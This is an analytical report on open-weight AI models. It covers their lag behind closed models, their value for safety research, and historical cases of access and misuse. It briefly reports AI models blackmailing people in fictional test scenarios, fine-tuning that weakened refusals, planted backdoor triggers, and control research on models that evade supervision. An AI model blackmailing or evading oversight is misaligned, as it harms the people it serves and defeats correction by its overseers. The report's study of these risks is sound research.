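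The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the draws. The average lag was four months, but it grows to six if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's.

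The generous rule is useful for finding when the two models became hard to tell apart, but the strict rule is better for judging what a release adds, because a model that beats its rival in only 5% of draws is probably still worse. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

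The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, according to Raschka, and 93 days behind on December 3. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind. An average over all days, like Epoch AI's, will therefore usually be longer than an average over release days.

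The testers disagree about the trend. Epoch AI's 2026 lag is slightly longer than its average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, while AISI's cybersecurity lag became shorter. By October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. In mid-2026, *Prediction* (2026), by the hosting company Doubleword, fitted a line to the lag on one index and projected that the lag would reach zero around December 3. The company cautioned that a single benchmark doesn't give a complete picture, and on December 3 the best open model was still three months behind.

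Someone deciding whether to release the weights of today's best closed model wants to know how long open developers will take to match it, but all of these estimates measure the lag only for capability levels that open models have already reached. *How far behind are open models?* raises this problem with OpenAI's o1-preview, which DeepSeek R1 matched after 4.3 months. That could count as the lag in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or in January 2025, when R1 did.

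The most important case is the jump in hacking ability in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. AISI warned that its figure of four to seven months did not predict how soon open models would repeat the jump. Three months later, in July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and found that the best open model had not matched it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. On 41 tests that use flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models did so in about 20.

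### Hardware, price and hosting

Running the largest open models requires a data center or a rented part of one. At reduced precision, Amazon's Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, would fill the memory of 14 Nvidia H100 chips, and Kimi K3 would fill that of 35. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers with three kinds of Nvidia data-center chip newer than the H100. It used a reduced-precision version, which seems to be what Z.ai serves to its customers.

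Frontier capability reaches ordinary computers later, through smaller open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Someone with only a home computer gains almost nothing directly from the release of a trillion-parameter model and has to wait for a small model that does the same work. Other developers might train that small model sooner if they can learn from the large one.

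Price is also a barrier, and open models lower it even where an equally capable closed model is on sale. AISI estimated that a long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. The wartime reprints of German books had their effect mainly by lowering prices, so a release may increase use among people who technically had access already, an effect the lag does not capture.

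Most of the visible use goes through hosting companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That is about twice the volume OpenAI had reported for its API at the end of March. The comparison makes Fireworks look larger relative to OpenAI than it is, because the dates are five months apart and OpenAI's figure excludes people who use ChatGPT. Token counts also do not measure value, since a cheap model encourages people to use more tokens.

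Cloutier and colleagues also argue that people now use open models for a different kind of work. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. If so, programmers are among the first professionals to benefit from open models. They already have the complements, because they know how to connect a model to their tools and can test what it writes.

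Chinese companies make the strongest open models. Raschka puts the best American one, Ergo, about three months behind the best Chinese one. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper Chinese models. But a model's origin is a poor guide to who runs it. A company in Ohio can use Kimi through an American host, and nobody can count the private copies. Download totals are an unreliable substitute, since automated systems may fetch the same file many times and one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people.

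Economists do not yet seem to have used a weight release as an access shock and measured its effect on firms or software developers. The studies of share prices and bond yields measure what investors expected, and the AlphaFold studies cover a specialized tool. A delay between launching a hosted model and publishing its weights could help separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the weights. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A researcher could compare companies that can't send their data to outside servers with similar companies that can, before and after the weights appear. But two weeks is probably too short to see much, and Z.ai announced the date in advance.

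### What one release adds

The lag gives a first estimate of what a release adds to the spread of capability. Suppose that a developer publishes a model at time R, and that without it someone else would publish a comparable open model L months later. A person who has the complements by time C can start using the capability at R or C, whichever is later. Without the release, they would start at R + L or C, whichever is later. The release therefore gives them

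head start = max(R + L, C) − max(R, C)

For someone who is ready on the day of release, this is simply L. A release brings the capability forward by the lag, and after that everyone would have had it anyway. People who need time to get ready gain less:

| When the person has the complements | Head start if L = 4 months | If L = 7 months | If L = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of release | 4 | 7 | 12 |
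| 3 months later | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 months later | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 months later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect can grow faster than the lag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 organizations become ready each month after the release. If the lag is L months, the first gain nearly L months of use and the last almost none, for a total of 100 × L²/2 months. That is 800 months at a lag of four, 2,450 at seven and 7,200 at twelve, so tripling the lag makes the total nine times as large.

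This calculation assumes that people get ready at the same pace whether or not the model is out. The American chemists who licensed German patents could start learning to use them only once they had them. If model users are in the same position, the release starts everyone's learning L months earlier, and even the slowest gain the full L months. Much of the skill of using one language model carries over to another, so released weights probably fall between these two cases. An organization that can't use hosted models at all is closer to the chemists.

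How much a head start matters also depends on how fast models improve. The Decoder reports estimates by Lyptus Research, which measures hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks a model can do. This length has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about the same amount of time. At that rate, a newly released frontier model can do tasks 1.6 times as long as the best open model can if the lag is four months, 2.3 times as long if it is seven, and 4.3 times as long if it is twelve. Progress has been uneven, and the April jump was faster than the trend.

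Epoch AI estimates that open developers take four months on average to match a capability, and AISI estimates up to seven months for cybersecurity. A twelve-month lag is longer than these current estimates, but it could occur if a capability were unusually hard for open developers to match or if the leading ones stopped publishing.

The lag is the right number only for a developer that publishes a model at the closed frontier. For a model that trails the frontier, the relevant number is the time until the next comparable open model would appear. When Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, the higher-scoring open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been out for four weeks. Ergo therefore did not raise the level of openly available capability, though it helped users who avoid Chinese models or lack the hardware for a larger one. K3.1 Pro did bring capability forward, by at least 29 days, since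 no other open model had reached its score by December 3.

The estimate also holds only for one release at a time. Each developer can correctly say that another open model would arrive in a few months, but if all of them held back for that reason, none would arrive. A government that restricted every open developer would delay the capability by much more than four or seven months. The lag depends on the releases themselves, because open developers study and build on one another's models. If a closed developer published frontier weights, its competitors could learn from them, and later open models would probably come sooner. The capability would then spread further than the lag alone predicts.

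## What open weights add to safety research

AI safety researchers study how models fail and how to prevent it. They can already rent the strongest models, so published weights help them only with work that is difficult or impossible with a hosted model. The signatories of the open letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 suggest that AI may not be safe unless more people can examine models and fix their weaknesses.

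The historical studies support part of this. Opening access brought in new people and topics, as with the engineered mice, and helped most where access had been the main barrier. The break of 1914 suggests that access to the very best research matters most. If AI follows the same pattern, published weights should bring new people and questions into safety research but do little for researchers who have a good substitute or lack the hardware. Frontier weights should help somewhat more than weights a few months behind.

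### What researchers need weights for

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, looked at what scientists do with weights once they have them. The three work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They took eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, read the most-cited papers that mention them, and kept the 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison they read 137 papers that used closed models. They sorted everything the researchers did into eight kinds of use:

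| Use | What the researcher does | Are weights necessary? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further for a particular task | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Studies the model's parameters and internal activity | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrinks the model so that it needs less hardware | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Changes the model in some other way, for example to handle longer texts | Yes | 16% |
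| Continued pretraining | Adds general knowledge with a large new body of text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merges models, or joins a text model to an image model | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measures how the model runs on particular chips | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Sends the model text and studies its replies | No | Not counted |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. The papers on closed models varied much less. All 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the model, and none fine-tuned it. Miller and colleagues searched separately for papers that fine-tuned closed models and found eight. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers upload at most 512 megabytes of data, choose a few settings and see a few summary numbers about the training.

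The study shows that weights widen the range of possible research, as the historical cases would suggest. Miller and colleagues chose the 258 papers because they needed weights, so the study can't show how much research does. Most of the papers are not about safety, but some are. Researchers in Singapore found a few layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical to safe behavior, and edited them to make the models harder to trick. Another group used its knowledge of a model's internals to design images that controlled the model's output more than 80% of the time.

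Some important safety findings did not require access to model weights. One group weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of harmful requests by fine-tuning it on a handful of hostile examples through OpenAI's service. Harmless training data also weakened its refusals, which a customer would have had no reason to expect.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a hosted model is enough to prove that some model can do a certain thing. Measuring how a hosted model behaves is harder, because the developer can change it between experiments. On a test of recognizing prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Hidden instructions and filters also make it hard to know whether a behavior comes from the model or from the software around it. Mechanistic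 interpretability, which explains a model's behavior by its internal workings, is impossible on a fully closed model.

Developers also shut down closed models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of the papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, a third relied on at least one version that the developer had shut down by June 2026. Nobody can rerun those experiments as published. Suppose a safety researcher reports that a certain kind of training made a model more honest. If the developer then shuts the model down, other researchers can test the method on a different model, but they can't find out whether the original result was a mistake.

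Someone who wants to know why a model learned to deceive may need not only its weights but also its training data, which developers of open-weight models usually keep private. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* makes this case for the Olmo models, which the nonprofit developer publishes together with their data, code and intermediate versions. Developers can also publish research tools, such as Google's Gemma Scope, a set of small networks that break the internal activity of the Gemma 2 models into parts that people can interpret. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) cites Gemma Scope as a way that openness helps safety research in the long term.

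### Research activity after LLaMA

A weight release has been studied as an access shock for researchers, though not for firms. On February 24, 2023, Meta introduced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it offered to researchers. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare the activity of two groups on the code-sharing site GitHub: about 6,400 people who had contributed code to language-model papers, and about 4,800 contributors to popular projects unrelated to AI. After the release, the language-model researchers' weekly activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period.

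In Habibi's main estimate, activity rose by 135% among academics and 89% among researchers in industry. The industry estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the two groups differed, but changes to public code increased mainly among academics. This fits the historical pattern, since researchers at large companies were more likely to already have their own model. LLaMA was well behind the best closed models, so a model does not have to be at the frontier for its release to attract researchers.

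The size of the effect is doubtful. Language-model research was booming in early 2023, which would have raised activity in the treated group without affecting programmers outside AI. OpenAI also released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. When Habibi used only data from before GPT-4's release, the estimate was smaller but still significant. The figures also average each person's percentage change, so someone who went from one contribution a week to three counts as much as someone who went from 50 to 150. A regression on the raw counts gives 1.13. The small margin of error suggests this is a ratio, which would mean total activity rose by only about 13%.

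Habibi's study supports the prediction that open weights stimulate follow-on work. Habibi did not measure safety research separately, though, so the new work could have gone mostly into making models more capable.

### How much safety research depends on the frontier

A September 2026 analysis addresses the question more directly. It covers 521 AI safety papers and blog posts, published between 2019 and 2025, from three annual reviews of the field. A language model scored how much the main results of 477 of them depended on frontier models, and found too little evidence to judge the other 44. The most-cited group contains the papers with at least 45.8 citations a year.

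| What the main result required | All 477 contributions | The 96 most cited |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier capability or access was necessary | 2.7% (13) | 7.3% (7) |

The scores measure the model access that a result needed, which can differ from the access that the researchers used. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), for example, tested leading closed models in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone. DeepSeek-R1, which has open weights, also blackmailed in 79% of the main trials, so frontier access was helpful but not necessary. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) was one of the 13 contributions that depended on frontier access. It reported how OpenAI's o1, then among the most capable models, reasoned about written safety rules, and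 the study did not establish the result with any weaker model.

Fields within safety research differ widely in how much they benefit from stronger models. In interpretability, 86.5% of the 104 contributions needed either no model or only models behind the frontier, as did all 43 theory contributions. In evaluations, which measure what models can do and how they behave, stronger models were helpful but not necessary in 62.5% of cases. Control research had the largest share of contributions that depended on frontier models, at 8.9%. It develops ways to supervise a model that may be trying to evade supervision, and these are hard to test on a model too weak to evade them.

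The low overall figure is fairly robust to the scoring method. The author scored ten papers by hand and agreed with the language model on only five, but each disagreement was by one step and none involved the frontier-dependent category. Rewriting the instructions to favor one side or the other moved that category's share between 0% and 5% in a sample of 100. The line between research that stronger models helped and research that did not need them is much less certain.

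A count of published work also leaves out studies that researchers outside the frontier companies couldn't do because they lacked frontier weights, and better scoring can't fix this. The gap between insiders and outsiders gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Frontier capability or access was necessary for 6.1% of the contributions with an author at a frontier company, and for 1.1% of those from other known institutions. If access explains the whole difference, giving outsiders the same access would have raised the overall share from 2.7% to about 6%. That would still be a small part of the field, though the dataset also leaves out work that the companies never published.

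### The case for stronger models

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety research has to be done on frontier systems because some dangers appear only in the most capable models. The citation data give this view some support. Stronger models helped or were necessary in about 55% of the most-cited contributions, compared with 36% of all contributions. Frontier companies took part in 36.3% of the contributions whose authors' institutions are known, but in 52.0% of the most-cited ones. If the value of research is concentrated in a few papers, as the losses after 1914 were, an average over all papers will understate the value of frontier access.

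But citations are a weak guide to how much a paper improved safety. Well-known companies attract attention, and many people will cite a study of the newest model because they use it. Frontier companies also have large budgets and strong researchers, who might have written influential papers even with weaker models.

The most cited contributions tended to use both open-weight and closed models. Among all contributions with known models, 64.2% combined the two, compared with 72.0% of the most cited. Those that used only open-weight models made up 25.8% of the total and 12.9% of the most cited, while those that used only closed models through a public interface made up 8.2% and 11.8%. A plausible reason for combining them is that weights let researchers look for the cause of a behavior, and hosted frontier models let them check that it also occurs in the systems people use.

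The frontier-dependent share fell as models improved, from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. The yearly numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that safety research as a whole is becoming impossible without the newest models.

### Where a frontier release would add most

A safety project can need a frontier model, or it can need weights, and many projects need only one of the two. Publishing frontier weights adds most when a project needs both:

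| | Prompting is enough | The work needs weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker models show the behavior** | Almost any model will do | Existing open weights are enough, as in most interpretability research |
| **Only frontier models show the behavior** | A hosted frontier model is enough, as in many evaluations | Researchers need frontier weights or equivalent access |

The last case includes looking for signs of deception inside a model that is unusually good at deceiving, and testing whether a monitor that reads a strong model's internal activity can catch it breaking rules. Few published studies fall into this category so far, but it could include some of the most important ones, because safety researchers worry most about the failures of very capable models.

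Open models also trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months, so releasing a frontier model's weights lets researchers study a new behavior only that much sooner. The gain is larger after a sudden jump in capability, like the one in hacking ability in April 2026. A few months can matter a great deal if companies are already deploying the model, but they matter little to someone studying a general property of neural networks.

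Hardware limits who can use the extra months. In the papers that Dong and colleagues examined, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. A few institutions account for most use of models above 70 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when all institutions have equal shares and approaches 1 when one institution accounts for all use. In 2026 it was 0.90 for the largest open models and 0.82 to 0.83 for small ones. These papers cover language processing in general, and some researchers choose small models because their question doesn't need a large one. But a university group that can't run the largest open models today would gain little directly from a larger one.

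Closed models had the same index as small open ones, 0.82 to 0.83, so hosted services have spread across institutions about as widely. This complicates the prediction that weights will bring newcomers to safety research, because a cheap hosted model can attract them too. Weights have a clearer advantage in what newcomers can do once they arrive.

The evidence therefore suggests that open-weight models behind the frontier already give safety research most of the benefits of openness. Losing them would do much more damage than keeping the next frontier model closed. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalog of research findings about AI models, also supports this. In papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, most findings that relied on observing or intervening in a model came from open models.

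### Access without publication

A developer can give selected researchers deeper access to a closed model without publishing its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, outside testers can only send requests and read the replies, though the developer may switch off the model's filters or show them its reasoning. With grey-box access, testers also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word, and can fine-tune the model on their own data. With white-box access, they can read and change the model's internal activity and train it using their own methods.

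White-box access would cover most projects that need both a frontier model and its weights. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while testers run analyses through a special interface, or the testers can work at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous capability. The main risk is a leak of trade secrets or of ways around the safeguards, which they think developers can manage with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements.

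Outside testers currently get too little time with models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests that they should usually have at least 20 working days, but the testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, testers can use existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The historical studies suggest that vetting also has a drawback that more time would not remove. Much of the gain from opening access to mice came from unexpected people and subjects, but a vetting program has to choose its researchers in advance and will tend to favor known groups with definite plans. The researchers also have to depend on a company whose products they may criticize, much as Celera's customers had to reveal their ideas to a competitor. Vetted access is therefore a good substitute for publishing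 the weights when the question is already clear, such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but a worse one for exploratory research. Other scientists may also have no way to repeat the results.

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring each frontier developer to publish a small "analog" of its model to keep exploration open. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, train on the same data and learn from the larger model's outputs. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000. The smallest analog allowed for a model the size of Kimi K3 would have 14 billion parameters.

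Their case depends on safety methods transferring from small models to large ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave, then found a change to the internal activity of a model with half a billion parameters that disabled the trigger. After translation, the same change worked in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, cutting the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. In another experiment, researchers carried such changes from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. These results are encouraging, but all the models were small. Researchers also can't use an analog to study a behavior that only its larger relative is capable of, so analogs are more useful for interpretability than for control research.

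Funders can also help by paying for computing power. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, linked the funding behind 104,226 scientific papers to how each used AI models. Papers whose authors received credits for a company's cloud or AI services were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model and no more likely to fine-tune or extend one. Papers with donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to extend a model. Researchers can spend credits only with the company that issued them, but can run any open-weight model on donated hardware.

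The differences are small, and the funding wasn't assigned at random. The 3.8-point difference also shrinks to 1.1 points and loses statistical significance among papers with complete country information. Still, the pattern fits the case of the chemists who could afford the cheaper German books but not a laboratory. Providing hardware to run existing open weights may help more safety researchers than a new release they can't run.

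### The same weights speed up capability research

Published weights help everyone who works on AI, and safety researchers are a minority. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 at the conferences it covers. *Brainrot* (2026), using a different definition and set of conferences, puts the 2025 share at about 12%. In the sample of generative-AI papers in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), safety and reliability made up about 14% of academic output and 20% of corporate output. Definitions vary, but by any of these counts most of the research that a release stimulates would be on other topics.

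Much of the rest makes models more capable or cheaper to use. Compression, which appears in 27% of the CSET papers, lets people run the same model on less hardware. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2, an old open model, to show that a new algorithm could process long texts faster and with less memory. Many other researchers adopted the algorithm, including in at least seven other papers in the CSET sample. Some work contributes to both safety and capability. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton found a simpler way to train models to follow human preferences, which is a safety goal, and reported that it produced the strongest model of its size.

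A simple calculation shows which number matters. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when capability reaches a certain level, and that safety research has to be ready by then. A release raises the pace of safety research by a fraction a, and speeds up the approach of the dangerous level by a fraction b. The time left shrinks by a factor of 1 + b, so the amount of safety research done in time changes by a factor of

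(1 + a) / (1 + b)

If releasing a model's weights increases safety research by 20% and capability research by 10%, safety research grows about 9% relative to capability research. If both increase by the same percentage, the ratio doesn't change, however many new safety papers appear. The ratio can improve even when most of the new papers are about capability. For example, if 10 of 100 papers are on safety and 90 on capability, increases of 20% and 10% would add two safety papers and nine capability papers.

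b depends on the leading developers' progress, and outside papers are a poor measure of that. These developers already have stronger models than they could download, so weights behind the frontier should help them little, except through public discoveries such as the faster algorithm. Outside safety researchers have few other ways to study a model's internals, so a is probably larger than b for these releases.

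Frontier weights are a harder case. Releasing them would add safety research mainly through the few projects that need both frontier capability and weights, but it would also let every developer behind the leader study and build on the best model available. Both a and b would rise, and b might rise more. Vetted access avoids much of this problem because vetted researchers can study the model without giving it to the leader's competitors.

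Some of the new safety research would also address problems that the release itself creates. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2025) lists 16 unsolved problems and reports little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models. Research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning is valuable once powerful weights are public, but a developer that keeps its model closed has much less need for it.

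## What access shocks show about misuse

Most studies of access to knowledge would not have detected harm if it had occurred. Biasi and Moser counted citations to reprinted German books, so a paper on explosives counted the same as one on dyes. They also left out physics, the field that did most to change weapons in the 1940s. Iaria and colleagues treated chemists' work on poison gas as a complication to rule out. Glitz and Meyersson recorded East Germany's theft of industrial secrets as a gain in productivity.

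Measuring misuse requires records kept by someone other than the misuser. To study what happened when dangerous knowledge spread, researchers have used court records of witch trials, findings by historians and governments about which countries tried to build nuclear weapons, and logs of attacks on computer networks. None of these studies isolates the effect of access as cleanly as Williams's comparison of Celera's genes.

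### Witch-hunting manuals

Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was much older, but medieval authorities had rarely prosecuted people for witchcraft. In the fifteenth century, theologians developed a new theory that witches were conspiring with the devil and that judges had a duty to destroy the conspiracy. The *Malleus maleficarum*, published in 1487 by the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, combined this theory with practical instructions for investigating and convicting witches. It was the first printed handbook of its kind, and printers in nine cities had produced 28 editions by 1650.

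To test whether the book spread witch trials, sociologists followed 553 Central European towns and cities, about a quarter of which had held a trial. They took the year of each city's first trial from data compiled by Leeson and Russ (2017) in *Witch Trials*. They related first trials to the number of editions of the book printed in the previous ten years, recent trials elsewhere and each city's place on the trade routes, controlling for religious battles, weather and the form of local government.

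The odds of a first trial were about 30% higher when 2.8 editions had appeared in the past decade than when 1.1 had. Roughly one city in a thousand held its first trial each year, so the increase amounts to about one extra city every six years. But a single hunt could involve dozens of people, and cities that began trials influenced their neighbors.

This estimate is weaker than it looks. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the estimate compares decades with many editions to decades with few. Any other difference between those decades could explain the result. Cities closer to a printing press were no more likely to start trials. The sociologists reply that a book's content is the same however far it travels. That is fair, but it leaves the timing as the only evidence for the book's effect. Printers may also have reissued the *Malleus* because persecution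 was reviving and they expected to sell it. The sociologists point out that only five of the nine printing cities held trials, and three of those held none after 1489. But printers sold to a whole region, so trials in their own city are a poor measure of demand.

The evidence that cities copied one another is stronger. Trials nearby raised the odds of a first trial, and so did ties to other well-connected cities, although the size of the second effect depends heavily on which other measures of trade are included. Leeson and Russ explain the whole episode differently. Using data on more than 43,000 people tried in 21 countries, they argue that Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers by showing zeal against witches. The study of cities supports this only in part, because more religious battles in the previous decade were associated with more first trials, but battles close to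 a city were associated with fewer.

The harm also depended on who governed, because a manual could lead to trials only where a court was willing to follow it. Self-governing cities had nearly six times the odds of a first trial that other cities had. Members of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance, had 82% lower odds than non-members, although many of them were far from both the printers and the religious wars.

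The *Malleus* gave judges a method for prosecuting witches, but it also persuaded them that they faced an emergency. Someone who downloads a model to commit a crime usually has the motive already, so the case is a better guide to AI-written propaganda than to hacking.

### Civilian nuclear assistance

Reactors and trained physicists can serve a power station or a weapons program. From the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and other suppliers helped many countries build research reactors in return for promises of peaceful use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied on those terms.

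In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries had signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons program and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists, raised the likelihood. That same year, another political scientist, Matthew Kroenig, studied a narrower category of help: weapons designs, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and plants that make such material. He found that countries receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

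Neither result shows how much of the spread the help caused. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. Suppliers choose their customers too, and Kroenig's work suggests they gave sensitive help mainly to countries that shared an enemy with them. Those countries had a motive to build weapons even without the help. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so any estimate of what leads to success relies on very few cases.

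Nicholas Miller, also a political scientist, challenged the wider claim in 2017, arguing that the link between nuclear energy programs and weapons is overstated because the political effects of such programs work against their technical ones. A country with a civilian program attracts more scrutiny, so outsiders are more likely to detect a secret weapons project. It also has more to lose from sanctions if its reactors depend on foreign fuel and parts.

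If Miller is right, the danger of sharing a technology depends partly on what the supplier can still see and withdraw afterwards. A developer keeps some of that control over a hosted model but none over published weights, so the reassuring part of the nuclear record applies better to hosted access than to open weights.

### Published software flaws

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to break in. The program's developer repairs it with a patch, which protects only the people who install it. Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish a flaw at once or tell only the developer and wait. Publishing a flaw informs attackers and defenders at the same time, as releasing model weights does.

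Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at the security company Symantec, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that had used a software flaw before anyone published it. Their 2012 study found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before the flaws were published. After that, attacks using the same flaws increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

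A few attackers had the knowledge about ten months before publication gave it to everyone else. The study covers only flaws that attackers had already found. For those flaws, secrecy protected most people from the many less skilled attackers, but it also left the early attackers' targets without a fix.

Defenders respond to publication as well. In 2010 Ashish Arora and colleagues studied how quickly software companies fixed their flaws and found that publication made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A simple calculation shows what this is worth. If a flaw attracts *a* attacks a day and the daily chance of a patch is *h*, then

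expected attacks before the patch = a / h

As an invented example, suppose a secret flaw attracts 10 attacks a day and has a 1% chance of being patched each day. The patch takes 100 days on average, during which there are 1,000 attacks. If publishing the flaw raises the daily chance of a patch to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days. Publication then reduces total attacks only if there are fewer than 25 a day afterward. Its real effect is worse than this because many users install patches late and attacks on them continue.

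A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. In a 2006 study, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang examined records of attacks on decoy computers. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a company patched a flaw that had been secret, but fell when it patched one that was already public.

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used alerts from companies' intrusion-detection systems to compare attacks on software flaws that researchers had published in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. In their 2015 study, full publication made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total number of attacks. The effects were larger when many flaws were coming out at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all. An earlier study by Ransbotham, Mitra and Jon Ramsey found that selling flaws through a market, which passes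 them to the developer before the public, did reduce the number of attempted attacks. Neither study assigned flaws to a method of disclosure at random. A researcher may publish a flaw in full because the developer ignored a private warning, and a slow developer's customers would be easier targets anyway.

### What tips the balance

In these cases, the effect of openness on harm depended on whether attackers had another route, whether defenders could use the knowledge to make repairs, and what else an attacker needed. It depended little on how dangerous the knowledge sounded.

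| What spreads | Attackers' other routes | Defenders' response | What the harm also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witch-hunting manuals | Inquisitors' advice and the example of nearby cities | Rulers could refuse to hold trials | A willing court |
| Civilian nuclear help | Other suppliers or the country's own research | Inspections and sanctions | Weapons-grade material, money and years of work |
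| Details of a software flaw | Finding the same flaw independently | Patches, within weeks or months | Some skill |
| Open weights that help with hacking | Conventional methods, earlier open models, closed models that fail to block them | Patches, which the same model can help to write | Hardware or a host, and skill for the rest of the attack |
| Open weights that help with biological weapons | Published science and other models | Vaccines and treatments, often over years | Materials, a laboratory and practical skill |

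For hacking, releasing a model that can find software flaws is like publishing many flaws at once, except that someone still has to look for them. Defenders who look first can repair them. Biological weapons are closer to the nuclear case, because most would-be attackers lack the other scarce resources they need, but defenders cannot fix the problem quickly.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that running and adapting the largest models takes enough resources and expertise to concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. This somewhat reduces the concern about amateurs, but well-resourced actors include governments and organized criminal groups. A model small enough to run on a home computer would remove much of this protection.

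### What tests of open models measure

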